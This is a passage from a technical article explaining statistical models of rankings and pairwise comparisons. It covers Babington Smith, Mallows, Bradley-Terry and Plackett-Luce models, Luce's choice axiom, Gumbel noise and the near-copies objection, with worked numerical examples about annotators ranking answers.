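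The marginals also depend on which items are in the list. A ranks above B with probability 0.667 when the list contains only those two, 0.703 when we add C, and 0.725 when we add a fourth item as strong as C. The probability approaches 0.75 as we add more such items. Ailon's *Reconciling Real Scores with Binary Comparisons* calls the missing property pairwise stability, meaning that the probability of ranking one item above another is the same whatever other items are being ranked. Without it, deleting a poor answer from a list changes how often A ranks above B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

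Finally, the total takes a lot of computation. It has one term for every order, so ten items require about 3.6 million products of 45 probabilities each. *Probabilistic Zero-shot Classification with Semantic Rankings* (2015) notes that no closed formula for it is known. *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings* (Joe and Verducci, 1993) says that statisticians in the 1950s considered the full model computationally intractable, but that modern computers make it simple to use. That is true of a direct sum only when the list is short.

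### Adjusting the inputs

The same model can match the observed marginals if we give it different inputs. In the running example, we can enter 0.641 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.730 for A over C. After we discard the cycles, the marginals match the observed 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, and P(ABC) is 0.377. Suitable inputs exist for any table strictly inside the solid of ranking-consistent tables.

Joe and Verducci characterize the Babington Smith models as maximum entropy models. Among all ranking distributions with the same pairwise marginals, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly, has the Babington Smith form. Choosing it is reasonable when you know only the pairwise probabilities. But like any method that uses only those probabilities, it gives the same answer for groups 1 and 2, and its 0.377 for ABC is wrong for both. Finding the inputs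 also takes a lot of computation for long lists, because a direct search must recompute the sum over all n! orders at every step.

### Mallows's simplifications

The statistician Colin Mallows reduced the number of parameters in 1957. One of his proposals was to use Bradley-Terry strengths for the pairwise probabilities. The all-pairs product for ABC is then

v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)) × v(A)/(v(A) + v(C)) × v(B)/(v(B) + v(C)).

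Every order has the same three denominators, so they cancel when we divide by the total. This makes P(ABC) proportional to v(A)² v(B). In general, each strength is raised to the power of the number of items ranked below it. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, ABC gets 4² × 2 = 32, ACB and BAC get 16 each, BCA and CAB get 4 each, and CBA gets 2. These add up to 74, so P(ABC) is 32/74 = 16/37, as before.

The total is still a sum over n! orders. *Combining MM-Algorithms and MCMC Procedures for Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Mallows-Bradley-Terry Models* (Sawadogo, Lafon and Dossou-Gbété, 2019) uses sampling to avoid computing it. The program starts from any ranking and repeatedly proposes to swap two items. It always accepts a swap that makes the ranking more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new ranking's probability divided by the old one's. The total cancels in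 this ratio. The paper applies the method to 32 consumers' rankings of four salad dressings by tartness, and estimates strengths of 0.721, 0.156, 0.064 and 0.058. Under this model, those strengths describe the comparisons before any cycles are discarded, so 0.721/(0.721 + 0.156) = 0.82 is the probability that the first dressing beats the second in one such comparison. The share of full rankings that the model expects to have the first above the second is different.

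Mallows's best-known model is simpler still. It has a reference ranking and one probability p, above one half, that a comparison agrees with that ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p and d is the number of pairs on which the ranking disagrees with the reference. If p = 2/3, then φ = 1/2 and each further disagreement halves the probability.

Here the total has a short formula. We can build any ranking by inserting the items one at a time in their reference order. The second item can go in two places, creating 0 or 1 disagreements. The third can go in three places, creating 0, 1 or 2, and so on. The total is therefore (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)⋯, with one factor for each item after the first.

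The marginals still shift, though not for every pair. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) gives a formula, which it credits to Mallows, in which the marginal for two items depends only on φ and how many places apart they are in the reference ranking. Adjacent items keep the probability p. With p = 2/3, items two places apart have a marginal of 0.762 and items three places apart have 0.838. Adding an item at the end of the reference ranking therefore changes none of the existing marginals, but inserting one between A and B raises theirs from 0.667 to 0.762.

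### When multiplying is legitimate

The all-pairs product is appropriate when there is one true ranking and the comparisons are noisy evidence about it. Suppose all six orders are equally likely at first, and we then receive one piece of evidence about each pair. On its own, the evidence about A and B would make us 2/3 sure that A is truly above B, and the other two pieces would give 2/3 for B over C and 4/5 for A over C. If the errors are independent given the true ranking, then by Bayes's rule we multiply the three pairwise probabilities for each order and divide by the total over all six orders, which gives a probability of 16/37 that ABC is the true ranking.

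The shift in the marginals is now correct. We should be more than 2/3 sure that A is above B, because the strong evidence for A over C also favours A over B. The evidence for B over C favours B over A, but it is weaker, so the probability that A is above B rises to 26/37.

Elkind and Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* traces this approach to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Condorcet treated votes as noisy estimates of a correct ranking. In his model, each voter judges every pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and starts again if the judgments contain a cycle. The votes therefore follow Mallows's model with the true ranking as the reference. The restarts don't affect the comparison between possible true rankings, because the total probability of judgments without a cycle is the same for each of them and cancels.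 Peyton Young later formalized the argument. The most probable true ranking is the Kemeny ranking, the one that disagrees with the votes on the fewest pairs in total.

The fifteen annotators make 45 pairwise judgments in total. ABC disagrees with 13 of these, ACB and BAC with 18 each, BCA and CAB with 27 each, and CBA with 32. If every judgment has a one-third chance of error, each disagreement halves a ranking's likelihood, and ABC has a probability of about 94%. This is our confidence that ABC is the one true ranking, not the share of annotators who rank the items ABC, which is only 8 of 15 in group 1. With 150 annotators in the same proportions, our confidence would rise to practically 100%, but that share would not change. The calculation is therefore unsuitable for studying real differences in taste, because it treats every minority preference as a mistake.

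The top item in a Kemeny ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. To find the most likely best item, Elkind and Shah add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put a given item first. When judgments are very accurate, the most likely best item comes first in some Kemeny ranking. When they are barely better than chance, it is a winner under the Borda count, which gives an item one point for every item ranked below it on each ballot. Exact calculation is NP-hard at a general noise level, so they study a variant in which the truth may contain cycles, as might happen when people compare items on several qualities at once. Because no outcome has to be discarded, the comparisons are independent, and a computer can find the most likely winner quickly.

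A model can also allow for both mistakes and differences between people. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017), which analyses listeners' judgments of which sounds seem more human, gives each listener their own hidden ranking. A listener's answers are independent given that ranking, and any cycles come from mistakes. The probability of a listener's set of answers is then the sum, over all possible rankings, of each ranking's probability times the probability of the mistakes it would imply. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) uses the same kind of model with a single error rate. Setting that rate to zero allows only sets of answers that fit a ranking.

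All these calculations depend on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when comparisons share an item. A listener who mishears one sound will probably misjudge it in every pair that contains it. Multiplying the probabilities would count this one mistake as several separate pieces of evidence and make us too confident.

### Products of experts

Researchers now use a similar product to rank texts with language models. A model compares two texts and gives a probability that the first is better, but comparing every pair takes a lot of compute when there are many texts. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) treats each comparison as an "expert" with information about the difference between two texts' scores. It multiplies the experts' distributions and finds the scores that maximize the product.

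This product is over possible scores, which can take any values, whereas the Babington Smith product is over rankings. Three scores always have an order, so no cycles need discarding. In one version, the expert for a comparison of A with B contributes

σ^p(A,B) × (1 − σ)^(1 − p(A,B)),

where σ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the scores imply for A over B. If we enter 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, the best-fitting scores correspond to strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the pairwise probabilities come out unchanged. The normalizing total has no effect on where the maximum is, so nobody needs to compute it. (The logarithm of such a product is a sum over pairs, a form that also appears in the training of reward models.) With many candidate texts, Liusie and colleagues got results similar to those from the full set of comparisons with as few as 2% of them.

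*Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) uses a language model's pairwise preferences to search for the most likely ranking, considering only some of the possible comparisons. This kind of search also doesn't need the total of all the rankings' scores, since it only has to find the ranking with the highest score. It produces a single ranking rather than a probability for each one.

Weighting all the experts equally can be a mistake. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying the contributions of several language models gives the same scores as averaging their probabilities first, so an erratic model counts as much as a consistent one. Qian and colleagues add a parameter for each model that measures how sharply its probabilities respond to differences in score, and estimate it without human labels. On a set of news summaries, this raised the average rank correlation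 with human scores slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. The method gives more weight to consistent judges, but these can still be wrong. Qian and colleagues point out that if most of the models share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, it may persist in the combined ranking.

### Rankings from noisy sorting

To get a distribution over rankings, we can also avoid cycles by comparing fewer pairs. People and sorting algorithms seldom compare every pair when ordering a list. If we run such an algorithm and decide each comparison at random using the pairwise probabilities, it always ends with a ranking.

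Ailon's 2008 version uses QuickSort, which picks one item at random as a pivot and compares every other item with it. The winners go above the pivot and the losers below, and the same procedure then sorts each group. With three items, the algorithm compares only the neighbouring pairs if the pivot ends up in the middle, and all three pairs otherwise. Each item is the pivot one time in three, so the probability of an order is one third of its neighbouring-pairs product plus two thirds of its all-pairs product. For ABC this is (20/45 + 2 × 16/45)/3 = 52/135. The probabilities of the six orders sum to 1 because the surplus in the neighbouring-pairs products offsets the shortfall in the all-pairs products.

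If the pairwise probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, this distribution's pairwise marginals equal them for any number of items. Sometimes the algorithm compares A and B directly, and A wins with probability p(A,B). Otherwise a pivot C separates them, with either A above C and C above B or the reverse. The odds that A ranks above B are then the odds of A beating C times the odds of C beating B, and in the Bradley-Terry model this product equals the odds of A beating B. If the odds do not multiply this way, the argument fails and the marginals can differ from the original pairwise probabilities.

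In 2018, El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues used noisy sorting to build a different distribution. The probability that a noisy sort produces a given ranking depends on the items' starting order, which determines the pairs the algorithm compares. An earlier model by Biernacki and Jacques averages this probability over all starting orders. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities for all starting orders and normalize the result. This gives a distribution with the same form as the Babington Smith model, except that some comparisons have larger exponents than others. For three items sorted by insertion, a comparison between neighbours in the final ranking has an exponent of 6, and the comparison between first and last has an exponent of 4.

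Such large exponents make the distribution very concentrated. With 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 as inputs, ABC gets a probability of 0.957 and A ranks above B 98% of the time. The model's parameters are therefore not the pairwise probabilities that annotators would produce, and a researcher has to fit them to observed rankings. The simple version with insertion sort, which has one reference ranking and one p, fitted better than Mallows's model on 170 of 213 real data sets with three to ten items. It also did better on 167 when the researchers fitted both models to half of the data and tested them on the other half. In the same kind of test, a general version with a separate parameter for each pair did better than the simple one on 188 data sets. These comparisons do not include the Babington Smith model, so they don't show whether sorting improves on it.

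The table compares three of the repairs for the running example.

| | Babington Smith, original inputs | Babington Smith, adjusted inputs | Random QuickSort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.432 | 0.377 | 0.385 |
| ACB | 0.216 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| BAC | 0.216 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| BCA | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| CAB | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| CBA | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| A above B | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
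| B above C | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A above C | 0.865 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The last two columns have the same marginals but different ranking probabilities. The Plackett-Luce model also matches these marginals, and it gives ABC a probability of 8/21, or 0.381.

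## How do Luce's axiom and the Plackett-Luce model stay consistent?

In the Plackett-Luce model, P(ABC) is also a product, but the six ranking probabilities sum to one without being divided by their total. The model combines Luce's choice axiom, which restricts how people choose one item from a set, with a second assumption that turns such choices into a ranking.

### The choice axiom

Marden illustrates the axiom with four drinks: Coke, Pepsi, 7-up and Sprite. Under the axiom, the probability that someone picks Coke from all four is the probability that they pick either cola, times the probability that they pick Coke when offered only Coke and Pepsi. It is as if they first decided to have a cola and then chose which one. Any other grouping, such as Coke with Sprite, must give the same probability for Coke.

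To state this in general, write c(x, T) for the probability of choosing item x from the set T, and c(S, T) for the probability that the item chosen from T belongs to a smaller set S. For two items, c(A, {A, B}) is just p(A,B). The axiom is that for every item x in S and every S inside T,

c(x, T) = c(x, S) × c(S, T).

If we write this equation for x and for y and divide one by the other, c(S, T) cancels, so the odds of x against y are the same in S as in T. Conversely, if the odds between items never change, the probabilities in S must be those in T scaled up to sum to one, which is the axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that the two forms are equivalent even when some probabilities are zero, provided we compare only odds that are defined.

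### From the axiom to strengths

Suppose first that no pairwise probability is 0 or 1. Then every item has some chance of being the choice from every set. To see why, imagine that nobody ever chose A from some set T. For any other item B in T, the axiom with S = {A, B} gives

0 = p(A,B) × (0 + c(B, T)).

Since p(A,B) is not zero, c(B, T) must be zero. The same holds for every other item in T, so all the choice probabilities would be zero, which contradicts the requirement that they sum to one.

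Now let U be the set of all the items and define the strength of each as v(x) = c(x, U). The axiom with T = U gives c(x, S) = c(x, U) / c(S, U), or

c(x, S) = v(x) / (sum of v over the items in S).

People therefore choose an item from any set with probability proportional to its strength. Hamilton and colleagues use the same argument and add that the strengths are unique up to a common factor, because v(x)/v(y) must equal the odds p(x,y)/p(y,x).

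In the running example, people choosing among all three answers pick A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7. These probabilities are proportional to the strengths 4, 2 and 1. When people choose between only A and B, they pick A with probability (4/7) / (4/7 + 2/7) = 2/3. For two items, Luce's rule is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Probabilities of 0 and 1

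Positive strengths never give a preference probability of 0 or 1, so unanimous preferences need a separate rule, which Luce added in his 1959 book. As Marden states it, if everybody prefers B to D, then removing D from a set that contains B doesn't change the probabilities of the other items.

Luce's 1957 version applied the equation above to every case, even when a preference is certain. This implies the added rule, because if p(D,B) = 0, the equation makes D's probability zero in every set that contains B, so removing D changes nothing. The 1957 version is also stricter than the 1959 version. Suppose everybody prefers B to D and people split evenly between B and C. When offered all three items, they then choose B half the time and C half the time. Applying the equation to the pair C and D gives 1/2 = p(C,D) × 1/2, so everybody must also prefer C to D. The 1959 version allows people to split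 between C and D.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the stricter version amounts to sorting items into tiers by a fixed order of preference, then choosing only from the highest available tier, in proportion to strength. The random part of the choice breaks ties between the items in that tier. If no item is always chosen over another, there is only one tier, and strengths alone determine the choice probabilities. The rest of this section assumes that case.

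### Building a ranking by repeated choice

Luce's axiom covers only single choices, so a ranking needs a rule for combining several. Luce proposed that a person builds a ranking from the top, choosing a favourite from all the items, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. Each choice depends only on which items are left. He called this the ranking postulate, and Ragain and Ugander (2019) call it repeated selection in *Choosing to Rank*.

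With the strengths from the axiom, the probability of the order ABC is

P(ABC) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C)) × v(B) / (v(B) + v(C)).

For n items the probability of the order x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product, over each place k from first to last, of

v(xₖ) / (v(xₖ) + v(xₖ₊₁) + … + v(xₙ)).

This is the Plackett-Luce formula. The last factor is always one, because only one item is left. In Plackett's horse race, v is a horse's probability of winning when the strengths sum to one. The runner-up is the horse that would have won without the winner. Marden also describes Silverberg's version, which uses a vase of infinitely many coloured balls. Each item has its own colour, and that colour's share of the balls is proportional to the item's strength. We draw balls one by one, ignore any colour that has already come up, and rank the items in the order in which their colours first appear.

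For the three answers, the formula gives:

| Order | Calculation | Probability | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 0.229 |
| BCA | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 0.057 |
| CAB | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21 | 0.048 |

### Why the probabilities sum to one

The probabilities of the two orders that begin with A share the factor 4/7. Their remaining factors, 2/3 and 1/3, are the probabilities of choosing B or C next, and they add up to 1. The two orders therefore add up to 4/7, which is the probability of choosing A first. The orders that begin with B add up to 2/7 and those that begin with C to 1/7, so the probabilities of all six orders add up to 1.

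The argument shows that the probabilities of all the orders sum to one for any number of items. We can group the orders by their first item. Within a group, every order's probability is the probability of choosing that first item times the probability of ranking the remaining items in the given order. If the probabilities of ranking the remaining items sum to one, the group's total is the probability of choosing its first item. These first-choice probabilities also sum to one, so the total over all groups is one. Since the claim is true for two items, it is true for three, then for four, and so on.

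This proof doesn't use the strengths. Ragain and Ugander show that the ranking probabilities from repeated selection sum to one for any choice probabilities, as do those from repeated elimination, which fills a ranking from the bottom. They also show that when the number of items is prime, the only products with this property that treat all items alike are those that fill the places of the ranking one at a time in some fixed order. They conjecture that the same holds for every number of items. The all-pairs product needed a correction because it isn't a sequence of choices that each use up one item.

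### Why the pairwise probabilities survive

Ranking probabilities can sum to one and still give the wrong pairwise marginals. Group 1 from the first section is an example, even though repeated choice can produce its ranking distribution exactly. Ten of its fifteen annotators rank A first, and eight of those ten rank B above C, so we would set the probability of choosing B over C to 0.8. We would set the probability of choosing A over C once B has been chosen to one, and do the same for choosing B over A once C has been chosen. The six ranking probabilities then sum to one, but B ranks above C for only ten of the fifteen annotators, so the marginal is 2/3 rather than the 0.8 we entered.

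With Luce's axiom this cannot happen. Follow the ranking downwards until the first of A and B turns up. At every stage before that, both are still available, along with some set of other items. The chance that the next choice is A or B depends on those others. But if it is one of the two, the odds are v(A) to v(B), whatever else remains. So whichever stage it happens at, A comes before B with probability

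v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) = p(A,B).

A or B must eventually be chosen, so this is the whole pairwise marginal. In the vase model, whether A or B ranks higher depends only on which of their two colours is drawn first, and balls of other colours only delay that draw.

We can check it against the table. The orders with A above B have probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21, which add up to 14/21 = 2/3. Those with B above C give 8/21 + 8/35 + 2/35 = 2/3, and those with A above C give 8/21 + 4/21 + 8/35 = 4/5. However many answers we add, A still ranks above B with probability 2/3, whereas under the Babington Smith model that probability changes with every addition.

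The same holds for larger groups of items. If we delete some items from a Plackett-Luce ranking, the order of the rest follows the Plackett-Luce formula with the same strengths. *Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models* (Guiver and Snelson, 2009) calls this property internal consistency. We can therefore combine rankings of different sets of items into one estimate of the strengths. For example, in the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock car series, 87 drivers took part but only 43 raced at a time. Each of the 36 races gives evidence about the 43 drivers in it, and we don't have to guess where the absent drivers would have finished.

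That doesn't make the estimates reliable when data are scarce. Guiver and Snelson compare their method with maximum likelihood, which picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Maximum likelihood ranked two drivers, Jones and Pruett, first and second for the season, though each had entered only one race. It also could not produce estimates for four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered, because lowering their strengths always improved the fit. An earlier analysis had left them out. Guiver and Snelson instead start from a spread of plausible strengths and update it with the results, which moves Jones and Pruett to the middle of the list.

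### What each factor is conditional on

The Plackett-Luce product for ABC is 4/7 × 2/3, and the neighbouring-pairs product from the previous section is 2/3 × 2/3. The first factor is smaller in the Plackett-Luce product because A has to beat both B and C to be first, while the pairwise probability 2/3 also includes people who prefer A to B but put C above both.

The second factor is the same number in both products, and Luce's assumptions justify using it as the probability of choosing B over C once A has been chosen. In the Plackett-Luce model, people who rank A first split between B and C in the same proportions as the whole population. The proportions are different among all those who rank A above B, whether or not they rank A first, because only 4/7 of them also rank B above C.

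Repeated choice restricts the distribution over rankings once there are four or more items, and Luce's axiom restricts it further. *On L-decomposability of random orderings* (Csiszár, 2009) describes the distributions that repeated choice can produce when the choice probabilities are free. They are the ones in which, once we know which items take the first k places, the order of those items is independent of the order of the others. The Babington Smith distributions also meet this condition, though the choice probabilities they need are complicated. With three items the condition rules nothing out, and all five free probabilities remain. With four items 17 of 23 remain, and with ten items 4,097 of 3,628,799. Luce's axiom cuts the number to n − 1, which is 2, 3 and 9 for three, four and ten items.

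That is a severe reduction, and there are models in between. Ragain and Ugander still build rankings by repeated choice, but replace strengths with two more flexible models of choice, in which the odds between two items can depend on what else is available. On sushi preferences, ranked-choice elections, NASCAR results and search results, these models predicted new rankings better than Plackett-Luce. They were about as good at predicting the top place and much better at predicting the places just below it. The drawback is that the probability of A ranking above B may no longer equal the probability of choosing A from that pair.

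### Testing whether pairwise data fit

All this starts from strengths, while a researcher usually starts from a table of pairwise probabilities and wants to know whether any strengths fit it. The axiom itself is no help here. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that it puts no condition at all on pairs, because the only smaller sets inside a pair are single items. The condition that does the work is the product rule of Luce and Suppes (1965). If no pairwise probability is zero, Bradley-Terry strengths exist exactly when, for every three items,

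p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) = p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C).

In words, three independent comparisons are equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction. In the running example both sides are 4/45.

The rule is necessary because, if we substitute the Bradley-Terry formula, both sides become v(A) v(B) v(C) divided by the product of the same three sums.

To show that it is sufficient, we build the strengths. Pick one item as a reference, say C, and set v(C) = 1. Give every other item a strength equal to its odds against C:

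v(X) = p(X,C) / p(C,X).

These strengths fit every comparison with C by construction. For two other items X and Y, the product rule for X, Y and C is

p(X,Y) × p(Y,C) × p(C,X) = p(Y,X) × p(C,Y) × p(X,C).

Dividing both sides by p(Y,X) × p(Y,C) × p(C,X) leaves

p(X,Y) / p(Y,X) = (p(X,C) / p(C,X)) × (p(C,Y) / p(Y,C)) = v(X) / v(Y),

so p(X,Y) = v(X) / (v(X) + v(Y)), as required. With the annotators' figures, A's odds against C are 4 to 1 and B's are 2 to 1, which gives back 4, 2 and 1.

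The proof uses only trios that contain the reference item, so we only have to check those. Ten items give 36 such trios, the same as the number of pairwise probabilities (45) minus the number of free strengths in the model (9).

If we divide one side of the rule by the other, we find that the odds around any cycle multiply to one, as in the example, where 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1. Hamilton and colleagues mention that some researchers call this an arbitrage-free condition. If exchange rates satisfy it, nobody can make a profit by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars. Real frequencies will rarely satisfy it exactly, so in practice we test whether the discrepancy is larger than chance would produce.

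Checking trios is no longer enough when some pairs are missing. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, no three items have all their pairs, but the four results constrain one another because the odds around the square must multiply to one. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that a general version of this rule is necessary and sufficient for any collection of sets. It covers cycles of every length, and each link can come from a set of any size that contains both items. For example, if people choose from A, B and C together, and otherwise only compare each of these with D, there is no complete trio of pairs to check. But if A does better against D than B does, people must also choose A from the three more often than B, or no strengths will fit. The rule allows for zero probabilities by skipping cycles with a link that nobody ever chooses. If no chain of comparisons connects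 two groups of items, the data do not determine the groups' relative strength.

### Three nested classes

Every Bradley-Terry table is ranking-consistent, because the Plackett-Luce model gives a ranking distribution with exactly those pairwise probabilities. Some ranking-consistent tables are not Bradley-Terry, and some pairwise tables match no ranking distribution. The classes for three items are listed below, each containing the one above it.

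| Class | Condition (no zeros) | Share of the cube | Example: p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | odds around the cycle multiply to 1 | 0 | 2/3, 2/3, 4/5 |
| Ranking-consistent | p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) lies between 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
| All tables | none | 1 | 0.9, 0.95, 0.1 |

The third column refers to the unit cube from the second section. The triangle inequalities cut off two of its corners, each with volume 1/6, so a table drawn at random from the cube has a 2/3 probability of matching some distribution over rankings. The Bradley-Terry tables form a curved surface inside the remaining region. Because a surface has no volume, the probability that a random table fits Bradley-Terry strengths exactly is zero.

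Rejecting the Bradley-Terry model therefore does not show that people lack rankings. In the first section's example with 70% for A over C, the sum around the cycle is 1.63, well within the bounds.

### Gumbel noise

In Thurstone's random utility model, an item's value on each occasion is a fixed value u plus fresh random noise. Luce's axiom does not include such a process, but Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows how closely the axiom and the model are related.

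Holman and Marley had already found that Gumbel noise produces Luce's rule for sets of every size, with strengths v = exp(u). Gumbel noise, which Yellott calls double exponential, falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

The proof turns the values into waiting times. If Y has an exponential distribution with a mean of one, then −log Y has a Gumbel distribution. An item's total is u − log Y = log(v/Y), so the item with the highest total has the smallest Y/v. Y/v is the waiting time for an event that occurs at random at a constant rate v.

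Imagine three alarm clocks that ring at random, A's at a rate of four times an hour, B's twice and C's once. The probability that A's rings first is found by adding up, over every moment t, the chance that it rings then and the others have stayed silent:

∫ 4e^(−4t) × e^(−2t) × e^(−t) dt = 4/7,

with t running from zero to infinity. This is Luce's rule. The clocks also have no memory, so after A's has rung, the contest between B and C is what it would have been if they had just started, and B's rings next with probability 2/3. The clocks therefore ring in the order ABC with probability 4/7 × 2/3, and drawing all the values once gives the same distribution as choosing repeatedly. Marden is inclined to think that this agreement is a fluke and not a sign of a deep connection, though he says he may be wrong.

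Yellott proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, and the axiom holds for choices from three items as well as from two, then the distribution must be Gumbel. If we assume the axiom only for pairs, the difference between two noise terms must have a logistic distribution, and Yellott found other noise distributions with that property, though none of them are natural. The result also depends on independence, because adding the same random amount to every total makes the totals no longer Gumbel but leaves their order, and therefore the choices, unchanged.

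He also gives a reason to use Gumbel noise. Suppose a person chooses between coffee, tea and milk, first with one cup of each and then with ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. In Thurstone's framework, the person with ten cups of each compares the highest of ten draws for each drink. The highest of ten Gumbel draws is a Gumbel draw shifted up by log 10, and since all three drinks get the same shift, the probabilities do not change. Yellott proves that only Gumbel noise has this property for every number of cups, so Thurstone's framework and this requirement together imply Luce's axiom.

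### Thurstone's normal noise and other random utilities

Thurstone himself used normal noise, which breaks the axiom. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 2/3, the normal model makes p(A,C) 0.806, while Bradley-Terry makes it 0.8. It would take thousands of comparisons to tell the two apart, and Luce published a table showing how little they differ on pairs.

The two models differ more when people choose from all three items. With normal noise, people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.593, 0.287 and 0.121, while Luce's rule gives 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. Under normal noise, the odds of choosing B over C rise from 2 to 1 when only those two are available to about 2.4 to 1 when A is added.

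The normal model is still as consistent as Luce's. As in every random utility model without ties, a single draw of values determines both the ranking and the order of every pair in it, so B ranks above C with probability 2/3 regardless of what else is in the list. Some random utility models also produce the cycle of 2/3 preferences, which no set of Luce strengths can fit. Luce's axiom is therefore sufficient for consistency between pairs and rankings, but not necessary.

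Mixing the two methods can change the pairwise probabilities. If someone ranks the items by repeated choice but draws new normal noise at each stage, B ends up above C with probability 0.593 × 2/3 + 0.287 = 0.682 instead of 2/3. Repeated choice preserves the pairwise probabilities if the choices obey Luce's axiom, and a single draw preserves them with any noise.

### Best first or worst first?

People can also build a ranking from the bottom, by removing the worst item, then the worst of those left, and so on. Suppose these choices also follow the axiom, with a second set of strengths for how bad each item is. Rejecting B from the pair A and B is the same as preferring A, so both sets of strengths must give the same odds for each pair. The new strengths must therefore be the inverses of the old ones: 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C. People then reject A from all three with probability 1/7,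 B with 2/7 and C with 4/7.

For the order BAC, they reject C first and then reject A from A and B, which has probability 4/7 × 1/3 = 4/21. Choosing the best first gave 8/35. Here are all six orders:

| Order | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8/21 | 8/21 |
| ACB | 4/21 | 8/35 |
| BAC | 8/35 | 4/21 |
| BCA | 2/35 | 2/21 |
| CAB | 2/21 | 2/35 |
| CBA | 1/21 | 1/21 |

Both columns sum to one and have the marginals 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, so they are another pair of distributions that we cannot distinguish using pairwise comparisons. The share of people who rank C top is 1/7 under the first and 11/105, about a quarter lower, under the second.

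Luce proved in 1959 that with three or more items, the two directions agree on every order only if all the items are equally strong. Marden gives a short proof. The two products for ABC are equal exactly when v(B)² = v(A) v(C). The strengths 4, 2 and 1 satisfy this condition, so ABC has the same probability in both columns. For ACB, the condition is v(C)² = v(A) v(B). Both conditions hold only if the three strengths are equal. The same argument applies to any three items, so all the strengths must be equal.

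The same asymmetry appears if people have one fixed ranking in mind and we ask only for their worst item. In the best-first column, A comes last with probability 11/105 and B with probability 30/105. The odds that people reject B rather than A are therefore 30 to 11 when C is in the set, but 2 to 1 when it is not. So choices of the worst item violate the axiom here, even though choices of the best item obey it. Yellott attributes this to the shape of the noise distribution. Picking the lowest total is the same as reversing every sign and picking the highest, but a Gumbel distribution with its signs reversed is no longer Gumbel.

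Yellott suggests a way for both best and worst choices to obey the axiom. When looking for the worst item, a person might reverse the fixed values but not the noise, which gives exactly the inverse strengths. But the best and worst choices then no longer come from a single ranking, and building rankings from them still gives the two different columns above.

Luce and Yellott counted the result against Thurstone's theory. Marden disagrees because his proof doesn't involve random values and so applies to any model in which the axiom holds in both directions. He thinks the result shows that a seemingly harmless axiom is quite strong. In practice, someone who fits a Plackett-Luce model without noticing that rank 1 means worst in the file is fitting the second column, and will usually get different probabilities for the same data.

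## What does Luce's axiom assume, and where does it fail?

Economists and computer scientists call Luce's axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is available. In the Gumbel version of the model, the random part of each answer's value is independent of the others, so knowing that someone likes B unusually well doesn't help us predict their opinion of any other answer. This assumption is hard to believe when two answers are nearly the same.

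### Near-copies

The economist Gérard Debreu made the best-known objection to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. The usual example now involves buses, as in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025). In it, half the population prefers red buses to blue ones, and people split evenly between two companies' red buses. The axiom implies that 2/3 of people choose a red bus when the blue bus and both red ones are available. But adding a second red bus gives people who prefer blue no reason to switch, so the share choosing red should stay at 1/2.

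The same thing can happen with answers to a prompt. Suppose B′ is a copy of B with a few words changed, and people split evenly on every pair of A, B and B′. The three strengths are then equal, and Luce's rule gives each answer a 1/3 probability of being the favourite. But if everybody who likes B likes B′ about as much, half the people rank both B and B′ above A and the other half rank both below it, so A is the favourite with probability 1/2.

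| Order | Luce's rule | Copies rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, B′ | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| A, B′, B | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, B′, A | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B′, B, A | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, A, B′ | 1/6 | 0 |
| B′, A, B | 1/6 | 0 |
| **A first** | **1/3** | **1/2** |

Every pairwise marginal is 1/2 in both columns, so no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal the error. The product rule from the previous section doesn't reveal it either, because equal strengths fit the pairs perfectly. The error grows with the number of copies. With nine near-copies of B, there are eleven equally strong answers, so Luce's rule gives A a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/2.

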